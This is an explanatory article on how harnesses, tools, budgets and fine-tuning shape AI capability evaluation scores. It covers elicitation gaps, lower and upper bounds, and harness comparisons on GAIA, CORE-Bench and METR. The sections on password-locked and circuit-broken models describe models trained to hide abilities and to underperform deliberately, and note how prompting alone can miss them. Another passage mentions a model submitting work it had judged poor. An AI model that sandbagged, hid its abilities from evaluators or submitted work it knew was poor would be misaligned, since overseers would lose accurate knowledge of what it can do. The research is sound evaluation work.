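# Whether AI capability tests with unrestricted tools and tuning show the most a model can do

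## What is being tested when a model is put through a capability evaluation?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, scores the results and reports a number, usually the share of tasks it solved. AI companies publish these numbers when they release new models, buyers use them to choose among products, and governments use them to judge whether a model could help someone write malware or plan an attack. Other types of evaluation include propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way rather than whether it can.

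Most of the systems tested are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more of it. Testing one used to be simple, because the evaluator just sent a question, the model replied, and a script checked the answer. Evaluators still run tests like that, but much of the interest has moved to agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps by running commands, editing files or searching the web. Since a language model produces only text, it needs other software to turn that text into action. This software, called the harness and often called a scaffold, builds the model's prompts, runs its tools, manages its memory and determines when the attempt stops.

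### One task from start to finish

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an invented example of a login page with a bug that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. The agent gets a copy of the faulty code and an instruction to fix it.

The harness first assembles the prompt, the text that goes into the model. Someone using a coding agent sees only their own request, but the model receives much more. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what comes before the request in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: general instructions written for the particular model, a definition of each tool, a note on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the agent's current folder. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call by name, such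 as a command line, a file editor or a web search. Software then splits the prompt into tokens, short pieces of text (often a word or part of one) that the model handles as numbers.

The model now produces either a final message or a request for a tool, perhaps a command to print the file that handles logins. The harness, not the model, runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. With the code now in its prompt, the model can propose an edit. The harness makes the edit and returns the result, and the model then asks to run the tests. The loop continues until the model writes a message with no tool request, or until the attempt runs out of time or money and the harness stops it.

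An attempt can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each one makes the prompt longer. Every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens it can handle in one call, input and output together, so the harness eventually has to remove text. Some harnesses drop the oldest material. Codex replaces the conversation with a summary once it passes a set length. Removing text can cause the model to fail a task, because the model keeps only what the harness puts in the next prompt. If the summary leaves out the fact that the page also accepts a null password, the model can't use that fact unless it finds it again.

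At the end, a grader scores the work. In Anthropic's example, automatic tests confirm that the page rejects empty and null passwords, other programs scan the code for errors and security flaws, a language model rates the code's quality against written criteria, and a further check confirms that the security log contains the right entry. Real coding tests usually use fewer checks. Graders mostly look at the state the agent left behind and give less weight to its own account. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, for example, the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators often run each task several times and average the scores.

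*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, describes the harness as controlling what the model sees, how its actions are carried out and when the attempt ends. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, divide the same job into six functions: turning raw feedback into something the model can use, choosing what goes into the prompt, controlling retries and stopping, carrying out actions, storing memory, and enforcing permissions and budgets. They place the task's environment and its criteria for success outside the harness. Otherwise, changing the harness could also change what counts as a solution, and scores from different harnesses would not be comparable.

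### What an evaluator can change

Somebody made a choice at nearly every step of that run. Prompts alone vary widely. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two published harnesses for tool use. One adds about 200 words to the task, which only specify the output format. The other adds about 2,000, including worked examples and a procedure for making and revising a plan.

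Tools differ in number and kind, and harnesses differ in how they handle mistakes. If a model writes a tool request with a stray comma, a strict harness records a failed call, while a lenient one repairs the request and continues. The way a harness handles memory also matters a lot on long tasks. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model that succeeds when the harness can search and retrieve earlier text may fail when the harness discards the oldest text.

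A model's score also depends on how much work it is allowed to do. A token budget limits how much text a model may read and write during one attempt, and a large budget lets it try a fix, find that it fails and start again. Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they produce before answering. The number of attempts matters too, as does the rule for counting them. Suppose an agent solves a task three times in four, and the evaluator allows three attempts. If one success is enough (a rule known as pass@k, for k attempts), the agent's chance of passing is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. If all three attempts have to succeed, the same agent's chance is 0.75³, or about 42%.

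Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, in this case to improve it on the kind of task being tested. Unlike the other options, it changes the model itself. An evaluator needs either the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or a fine-tuning service from the developer, and outside testers often have neither. Evaluators also have to choose whether to leave a model's safeguards on. A model that refuses every hacking task will score zero on a hacking test, however skilled it is.

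In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write B(M, H) for the score that model M gets under harness H on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. H includes tools, memory and budgets. Fine-tuning replaces M with a new model, M′. The score depends on both the model and the harness, but the notation doesn't imply that their effects multiply, or that a good harness helps every model equally. Results for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, show how much the harness can matter. The model scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, in a standardized harness called SEAL, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Both are scores of "Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro", so a reader who sees only one can't tell that the other exists.

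Even B(M, H) leaves out some factors that affect scores. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently, found that scores for open models also depend on which company hosts the model, because some hosts cut replies short or return errors that count as failures. *MedicalHarness* kept the serving software, context window and time limit fixed while swapping harnesses. Without such controls, a difference that seems to come from the harness may have another cause.

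### Three questions behind one number

People use evaluation scores to answer different questions, and they easily confuse three of them: which model is better under equal conditions, which finished product works best, and how much a model could do if people worked hard to help it.

A researcher comparing two models under equal conditions needs to run both in a shared harness, so the relevant scores are B(M₁, H) and B(M₂, H). A company choosing a coding assistant has little need for equal conditions because it will be buying a model and a harness together, often the native harness built by the model's developer. It should compare B(M₁, H₁) and B(M₂, H₂). Someone worried about misuse may be concerned with only one model, and needs the highest value that B(M′, H) reaches across all the harnesses, budgets and fine-tuned versions that a capable person might try.

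Evaluations that test different things can rank the same models differently. In an invented example, Model A scores 50% in a shared harness, 55% in its developer's product, and 70% after a skilled team has spent a month on it. Model B scores 46%, 60% and 62%. Model A is better under equal conditions, but B makes the better product. A can also do more with a skilled team's help, which a comparison of the products would not have shown.

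Zhu and colleagues argue for standardization only for comparing models, and they are happy for products such as Claude Code and Codex to keep competing in harness design. Zhang, Xu and colleagues are more skeptical of what readers can learn from a single score. They hold that it is well defined only as a property of the whole agent, and that treating it as a fact about the model takes further work that published results rarely include. Their criticism seems right for a score quoted without its harness. It is weaker when an evaluator runs several models in one named harness, though the resulting ranking still holds only for that harness.

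Official guidance now tells evaluators to decide on a purpose before they run an evaluation. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, announces draft practices that put objectives first. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the same advice. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union.

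### The same setup for every model, or the best setup for each

Evaluators follow one of two broad policies. One is a fixed setup, in which every model gets the same harness, prompts, tools and budget. As in any controlled experiment, if only the model changes, differences in scores come from the model. Zhu and colleagues compare this to a wind tunnel, where engineers hold the density, temperature and speed of the air constant so that only the shape of the wing varies. A fixed setup also removes the temptation to hill-climb, which means making small changes until the score on a particular test goes up. Epoch AI warns that evaluators risk doing this when they customize the harness for each model.

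There is also a practical argument for running models without any special effort to improve the results. The best prompts and harness differ from model to model, and there are far too many combinations to search. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), who describe maintaining a public library of more than 70 evaluations in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, chose this approach for that reason. They admit that it may favor some models by accident, since a plain prompt can suit one model better than another.

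Under an open setup, each model gets whatever interface, tools, budget and tuning bring out its best. The reason for doing this is that a bad result in an unsuitable setup is very weak evidence of what a model can do. The International Network argues that if a prompt works badly with a given model, the score does not show how the model would do with a suitable one. The argument is even stronger for tests of dangerous abilities. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, addresses what skilled or malicious users might get out of a model, and such users have no reason to stick to an evaluator's default prompt.

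Epoch AI recommends using a standardized harness to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out how far the best systems have come. The International Network similarly wants uniform grading, but lets the purpose of the test determine how strictly to standardize prompts and settings. This advice is sensible, but an evaluator who lets the setup vary still has to decide how much work to put into each model.

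### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Evaluators use the word "elicitation" for anything people do to bring out a model's best performance on a task, whether by prompting, tools, harness design, larger budgets or further training. Common techniques, according to the AI Security Institute, include prompting the model to break a problem into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and picking the best, and having several copies of a model criticize one another's work. The International Network defines elicitation a little more broadly, so that it need not aim for the upper limit of performance. Under its definition, an evaluator who wants to know how a model performs in ordinary use should elicit only that level of performance.

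The elicitation gap is B*(M) − B(M, H), the difference between the best score that model M can reach by any permitted means and its measured score. Some of the gap may come from trivial causes, such as a bug that cuts off the end of the instructions, or an agent that submits its work without checking it and with most of its budget unused. But closing the rest might take months of engineering.

Nobody can observe B*(M) directly, because evaluators only have scores for the setups they have tried. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 9.5 percentage points higher with Claude Code than in the SEAL harness. If the rules permit Claude Code, and leaving chance variation aside, the model's elicitation gap in the SEAL harness was therefore at least 9.5 points. Evaluators can't tell from these two runs how much more a third harness would have added.

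Elicitation can also push a score too high. If an evaluator adjusts prompts on the same tasks used for the final score, the setup may work well on those tasks but few others. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation and advises evaluators to tune on one set of tasks and take the final score from another.

Evaluators can say when they have tried only a small part of what they could have. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models with larger token budgets and repeated chances to submit an answer, but with only a single simple harness. The researchers present their results as a conservative lower bound on what extra computing power can achieve, and expect that more elaborate methods could change the scores materially.

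## Can a test result be a ceiling on what a model can do?

A model's ceiling is the best performance it can reach with a stated set of permitted tools, budgets and tuning. Call that set S. Each member of S is one complete setup, made up of a version of the model (M itself, or a fine-tuned version M′) and a harness H with its tools and budgets. The ceiling is the highest score in the set:

B*(M, S) = max B(M′, H), over all setups (M′, H) in S

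B is the true score, the average a setup would get over an unlimited number of runs on tasks of the same kind. Evaluators can only estimate it from a limited number of runs.

The definition has to mention S because the ceiling depends on it. If an evaluator who permits web search later permits fine-tuning too, S grows, and the ceiling rises or stays the same. People who seem to disagree about the most a model can do may have different sets in mind.

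### Why the best score so far is a lower bound

Suppose an evaluator tries a few of the setups in S, and call those few T. The best setup in T also belongs to S. The ceiling is at least as high as the score of every setup in S, so it is at least as high as the score of this one:

max of B over T ≤ max of B over S

The two sides are equal only if T includes one of the best setups in S. Suppose S contains six setups (three harnesses, each with a small and a large budget). An evaluator has tried four of them, and the best of those has a true score of 62%. The ceiling is 62% if neither of the other two does better, and higher otherwise. The evaluator can find out by testing those two. Testing every setup on a short, explicit list therefore gives a ceiling, within chance error, but only for the setups on that list.

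No evaluator can list every possible tool and way of tuning a model, let alone try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible prompts that are just 20 tokens long. Most are gibberish, but nobody has a rule that picks out all the useful ones in advance. Tools are even harder to list because many of them don't exist yet. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper on testing for dangerous abilities, pointed out that a model might one day use later models as tools, and these can't be tried on the day of the test.

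Taken literally, the phrase also permits too much. A file of answers is a tool, and training on the answers is tuning, so almost any model would have a ceiling near 100%. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) address the same problem for prompts in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They count a model as having a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the skill. For translating single French words, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary is not. This rule makes S more sensible, but S still can't be searched completely. As they note, it remains difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because a better prompt might exist that nobody has found.

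An evaluator can miss much of what a model can do, as a 2024 case shows. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a type of memory bug) in a hacking benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When Project Naptime ran the same model in a new harness, the model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when given several. The original 5% was a valid lower bound, but as a ceiling it was too low by at least 66 percentage points. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have got the best out of a model. A score may stop rising because the model has reached its limit or because the evaluators have run out of ideas.

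### When a reported score is too high

The argument above applies to true scores, but a reported score can be higher than the true one. An evaluator who tries twenty setups and reports the best result has partly selected for luck, since the winning setup is likely to be one whose score was raised by chance errors. Like tuning on the test tasks, this can push the reported score above the most the model can do, so that it is no longer a lower bound on the model's ability.

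Evaluators can fix most of this by scoring the chosen setup on a test set of fresh tasks, kept apart from the development set used for tuning. Chance can still raise or lower the result, but an ordinary margin of error now accounts for it. For example, if the setup solves 60 of 100 fresh tasks, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that its true score, and therefore the model's ceiling, is at least 52%.

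The tasks have to be new to the model as well as to the evaluator. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin cite research that found GPT-4 had largely memorized a published set of cause-and-effect problems. A high score on those problems is weak evidence that the model can reason about causes.

Even a clean lower bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a system that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. It will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but it might do considerably better in real attacks, where it could use approaches that the evaluators never tested.

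### What turns a result into an upper bound

Evaluators who want an upper bound have to settle for a smaller claim. Let A be the setups that some particular group of people could actually build, such as the customers of an online model over the next six months. If the evaluators' best setup is at least as good as anything in A, then

max of B over A ≤ max of B over T ≤ max of B over S

The same score is now an upper bound on what those customers can do and a lower bound on what the model could do with unlimited help. The lower bound is true by logic alone, but the upper bound rests on an assumption about people that running more tasks won't confirm. The allowance for chance error also goes in the opposite direction for an upper bound, so an evaluator who saw 60 successes in 100 should use the upper end of the margin, about 68%.

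A test result is easiest to defend as a ceiling when evaluators have something that later users lack. According to Barnett and Thiergart, this could be a version of the model without safety training, or the ability to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. The advantage ends if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, because attackers can then do whatever the evaluators did. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a nation-state, whose abilities are mostly classified and so hard to estimate. They accept that evaluations could in principle bound misuse, but judged in 2024 that existing ones fell well short of this.

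*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes the evaluator's task as finding a "bounding adversary", a stand-in at least as dangerous as the people it represents. Suppose a developer is worried about terrorists acting alone and hires 100 full-time contractors to try to misuse the model. The contractors probably outnumber such terrorists and are probably more skilled, so their failures are a reasonable guide to what the terrorists would also fail to do.

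Whether a test result is a ceiling also depends on conditions staying the same. Redwood doubts that any developer can create a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community, which will keep publishing better harnesses and training methods for years. A developer that keeps control of its model can repeat the evaluation as methods improve and respond if the scores become worrying, but a developer that releases the weights doesn't have that option. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers carry out thorough elicitation before any such release and publish their results as lower bounds.

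Redwood defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound, while Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations cannot establish one. Separating S from A resolves much of this conflict. Redwood's bound covers particular models in a particular deployment, whereas Barnett and Thiergart deny that evaluators can bound the model's full potential, which is a claim about S. They still disagree on the practical question of how often anyone can justify the assumption about A.

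### Bounding people and bounding inputs

Everything so far concerns what people could do with a model if they tried. Redwood Research calls this human-bounding elicitation. It separates this from generalization-bounding elicitation, which aims to put an upper bound on what a model might do when inputs in real use trigger behavior that the test inputs did not. This can happen without anyone attacking the model. A model could do badly on a dangerous task during testing and well on a similar one in real use because of some difference that no evaluator thought to vary.

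A large team of skilled testers is a good way to account for human attackers, but it works poorly when a model fails every test for some reason internal to it. A hundred contractors may then all see the same failure. The model might be averse to harmful tasks, underperform deliberately, or imitate how a person would do the task when it has a better method of its own.

Redwood examines two ways to rule out such causes. One is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version the developer has trained to go along with any request. That training should remove faults that affect many tasks, such as a general aversion to harm. But it may leave faults that affect only a few tasks, so the developer needs separate evidence that those are unlikely.

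The other is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. This works only if the fault appears in the training tasks as well as the test tasks, and training penalizes and removes it. Redwood imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who uses five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, and that task is in the test half, training does not address the problem.

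Fine-tuning also needs good examples, or at least someone who can recognize good work. People may be unable to provide either when the model is better than they are or works differently. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training such an agent to copy the experts could make it worse.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that, for misuse, evaluators need to worry only about abilities that people can draw out. But a system pursuing aims of its own might use abilities that no human evaluator had discovered.

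### Tests on models with hidden abilities

Nobody knows the ceiling of an ordinary model, so nobody can tell how close an elicitation method has come to it. Researchers have therefore hidden a known ability in a model and checked which methods recover it.

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned open models of about 7 billion parameters to be "password-locked", meaning that they performed well when the prompt contained a password and imitated a much weaker model when it didn't. Performance with the password gave the researchers a known target, which they then tried to reach without the password. The tasks included writing code, solving math problems, finding errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

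Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. On tasks that called for long answers, one demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, although multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations of one type of math problem also recovered performance on the other types. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. When they came from a weaker model, scores often stayed far below the target, however many the researchers used.

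They also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model's own correct answers without giving it demonstrations. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in finding errors. It worked less well in math, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. An evaluator would have the same difficulty with a model that almost never succeeds at a dangerous task.

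*The Elicitation Game* (February 2025) made the abilities harder to find by adding circuit-breaking to some of its password-locked models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which works with similar models, explains that password-locking alone trains only a model's output, while circuit-breaking trains its internal representations to differ when the password is missing.

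The researchers compared three ways of getting the abilities back: prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning. Prompting included showing the model worked examples and writing the first words of its answer for it (prefilling). Activation steering changes the model's internal signals while it runs, but not its weights.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both types of model, but steering did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. Combining techniques generally helped, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it. Testing the circuit-broken model's coding with prompts alone would have underestimated its ability, and the scores would have given no sign of the error. Outside testers who can't fine-tune a model face the same problem.

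Fine-tuning may not find everything a model can do. Researchers trained these models to underperform, and a lock added by training may be unusually easy to remove with more training. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on a tiny model of 18 million parameters. Versions locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as versions locked afterwards, though all of them eventually unlocked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) similarly cautions that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform without having been deliberately trained to.

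The known target is also limited because it is the score of one setup, the locked model with its password, and a better harness might beat it. Redwood Research similarly notes that a stress test can only check whether elicitation recovers a level of performance somebody has already observed. So these experiments can prove that a method is inadequate, as steering was here, but a method that passes might still miss abilities that no one knows how to plant.

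### What it means for a model to have a capability

Whether an open setup is the right way to measure a capability depends partly on what a capability is. Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, a creature's underlying knowledge or ability, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to AI. Babies who drop their toys may know that things fall but have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed babies objects that seemed to float, the babies stared at them longer than at supported ones, apparently surprised. This test revealed the babies' competence by removing the need for hand control.

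Language models can also have a competence and still fail a test of it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that every failure on a test means the model lacks the competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format but show the relevant competence in the probabilities they assign to the possible answers. An evaluator who accepted only answers in that format would have missed this competence.

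Firestone also describes a case in which removing an obstacle didn't reveal the missing ability. Chimpanzees raised around people don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are wrong for it. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Test results give only a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure is still evidence of a missing ability when someone has identified the likely obstacle, removed it, and seen the failure persist.

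Under Harding and Sharadin's precise definition, an AI model is able to do something if there are some background conditions, such as a prompt and a way of sampling its output, in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". They use "tries" in a non-mental sense, counting an output as an attempt at a task if aiming at that task best explains the output. Their test is whether the answer changes when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task and stays the same when the change is irrelevant. For example, a model that replies "57" when asked for 23 + 34 should give a different answer for 24 + 34 but the same answer for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model that says 57 because it is following an instruction in the prompt to say 57 fails the test.

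Harding and Sharadin favor letting the setup vary between models. They argue that giving every model the same conditions confuses performance with competence, since the same prompt may hold back one model more than another. A fair comparison tests each model under the conditions in which it does best. The test for trying is supposed to stop evaluators from abusing that freedom by excluding prompts that give away the answer and successes that come from memory.

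The same account gives much less support to unlimited tools and tuning. Harding and Sharadin treat fine-tuning as creating a new model, and they say the same of very complex harnesses that chain many model calls. A score from either would then show what the new model can do, rather than the original. They do accept that a model learning a task from a tiny amount of fine-tuning is indirect evidence that it already had the ability. It is unsettled how small that amount must be, though *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions meant to separate training that brings out an ability from training that teaches one.

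For someone evaluating misuse risk, it hardly matters whether fine-tuning brought out a skill the model already had or taught it a new one, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model into a competent hacker can use the skill either way. That evaluator should include fine-tuned versions in S, as the definition of a ceiling above allows, and describe the result as a ceiling on what people can make from the model. Someone comparing the abilities that two models already have should leave heavy fine-tuning out.

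Harding and Sharadin's account also has the lower-bound problem. In their procedure, an evaluator tests a model under several sets of background conditions and concludes that it lacks an ability if there is no set in which it reliably succeeds. One successful set is enough to show that the model has the ability, but the evaluator would have to test every possible set to show that it doesn't, and the procedure covers only some of them.

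Not everyone would define a capability by the best case. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for evaluations to state their theory of capability, examines several statistical models that treat it as something evaluators recover only on average. In the simplest, a model's score on a question is its ability plus random error. The paper then adds a term for how the evaluator happened to phrase the question:

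score = ability + effect of phrasing + random error

If a test phrases each question only one way, evaluators can't separate the model's ability from the effect of the wording. On this view, the remedy is to test many phrasings and account for the variation, and picking the highest-scoring phrasing would overstate the model's ability. An average across phrasings suits a company that wants to know how a model will handle ordinary customers' varied requests, but it would badly mislead someone trying to anticipate an attacker, who can keep trying prompts until one works.

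## How much do tools and harnesses change a score?

To measure the effect of a harness, evaluators run one model on the same tasks in two or more harnesses, so that only H changes in B(M, H). Many groups have done this, and the score differences they found range from almost zero to more than 30 percentage points.

### Three harnesses on general questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses on five models. The study was preregistered, meaning its predictions and planned analysis were public before any data came in. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model had three attempts at each of 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions.

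One harness, ReAct, is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In another, planner-actor-rater, the same model plays three roles: the planner proposes steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater accepts the answer or sends it back. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without using any tools and then follows it in a fresh prompt. These are the Level 2 scores (percent correct), leaving out runs that hit a particular software bug:

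| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Opus had the largest gap, 28 points between ReAct and planner-actor-rater. That figure excludes runs that hit the bug, which affected 314 runs in total, all with Anthropic's models and the two planning harnesses. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Excluding them may inflate the planning harnesses' scores, because the bug tended to occur after the software had trimmed a long history, and long runs are probably on harder questions. The real gap is likely between the two figures.

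The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser but no text editor, while the two planning harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. The gap for Opus could therefore come partly from the tools. Its scores in the two planning harnesses, which had the same tools, were only about one point apart. The Haiku and Gemini scores are better evidence that the structure of a harness matters. Haiku scored 26 points higher with planner-actor-rater than with planner-then-executor, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor.

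Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness because they should need less help. This held for Anthropic's models on Level 1, again leaving out the runs with the bug. The gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku, the weakest of the three, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2 the prediction failed, with gaps of 26, 22 and 28 points. The data fit two explanations. A poor harness may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard, or Level 1 may have been so easy for Opus that its scores could not vary much. A prediction that planner-then-executor would do best on questions with attached documents also failed, although there were only 16 such questions.

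Reasoning was off for every model, contrary to the preregistered plan, because its cost had proved hard to predict. That may have widened the gaps, since a model that reasons before it acts can do some of its own planning. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found a similar pattern in one small open model. With reasoning off, its score fell 11 points in a minimal harness but rose slightly in two fuller ones.

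Runs are also missing for 15 of the 30 combinations of model, harness and level, all of them involving Anthropic's models. The answers to these GAIA questions are public, so the models may have memorized some of them. Memorization would raise scores in every harness, so it would distort the scores more than the gaps between harnesses.

### The CORE-Bench case

In CORE-Bench, an agent must use the code and data from a published scientific paper to reproduce particular results. In late 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that runs many models in standard harnesses, tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness called CORE-Agent, and the model scored 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran it in Claude Code, where it scored 78%. The HAL team checked his result and published an account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

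The better result also cost less. HAL lists a cost of $87 on its page for *Claude Code* and $169 for the CORE-Agent run on its page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. According to a note on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, these estimates ignore the discounts that developers give for repeated input, so the true ratio may differ. Raising the model's reasoning setting didn't improve CORE-Agent's score, which was again 42% in the run HAL lists as *Claude Opus 4.5 High (November 2025)*.

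People often quote a final score of 95% for this case, but the last 17 points came from corrections to the grading. The original graders had marked some answers wrong over tiny rounding differences and rejected valid readings of vague questions. The team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks after checking them by hand, and dropped a ninth task because its data were no longer online. The old grading may also have lowered CORE-Agent's score. The fair comparison is therefore between 42% and 78%, both under the old grading, which puts the harness's effect at 36 points.

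Among other Claude models, Sonnet 4 rose from 33% to 47% in Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% to 62%, but Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42%. The benchmark has only 45 tasks, so that fall is about four tasks and could easily be due to chance. A gain of 36 points is about 16 tasks, which is much too large to attribute to chance.

The HAL team offers two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. Tuning of the 4.5 models is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Sonnet 4, an older model, gained 14 points.

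### Coding tests, interfaces and computers

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs taken from real projects, Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The Decoder reports that the scores ranged from roughly 55% to 72% across three harnesses. Epoch AI considers the harness the most important part of an agent test's setup, especially with weaker models. Starace's Level 2 results don't fit that last point well.

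These scores date from 2025. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 because of contamination, as it explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Contamination makes the scores a poor guide to absolute ability, but it matters less when comparing the same model with different tools or harnesses.

Prompts make much less difference on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI tried several prompts and randomness settings with an open model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. The scores ranged from 74% to 80%, no more variation than chance would produce with so few questions.

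A harness also needs a programming interface to connect to the model. Many developers support a common one, originally OpenAI's, which makes it easy to swap models but may support only some of a model's features. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 points between its own interface and the common one on tau-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer. Both companies have a stake in their own interfaces, but their figures suggest that an evaluator's choice of interface can lower a model's score even if the prompt stays the same.

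Even the computer that the agent works on can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that each come with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness under six settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit. Removing the limit raised the score by 6 points.

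Increasing resources to about three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes, which fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%. The score barely changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6, because agents could now use methods that needed a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models first install a large set of data-analysis packages. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution, whereas a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can succeed.

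The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added about 1.5 points. Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless they know the setups matched. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the time, memory and processing limits in version 4.0.

### When a new harness changes little

METR, a research organization that studies what AI agents can do, got a very different result with Claude Code. METR reports a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It usually runs models in one of two general-purpose harnesses, ReAct or Triframe. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step, has the model rate them, and carries out the best one. Critics thought these harnesses kept models from performing as well as they could.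 *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls METR's setup "almost certainly worse" than Claude Code and Codex.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. To account for chance, it recalculated the time horizons on many random samples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what we would expect if neither were better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it was probably no better and may have been slightly worse.

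Some failures came from behavior suited to a product with a user present. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more work, though no user was there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. METR also checked whether Claude Code had run short of tokens, but giving it four times as many barely changed the preliminary result.

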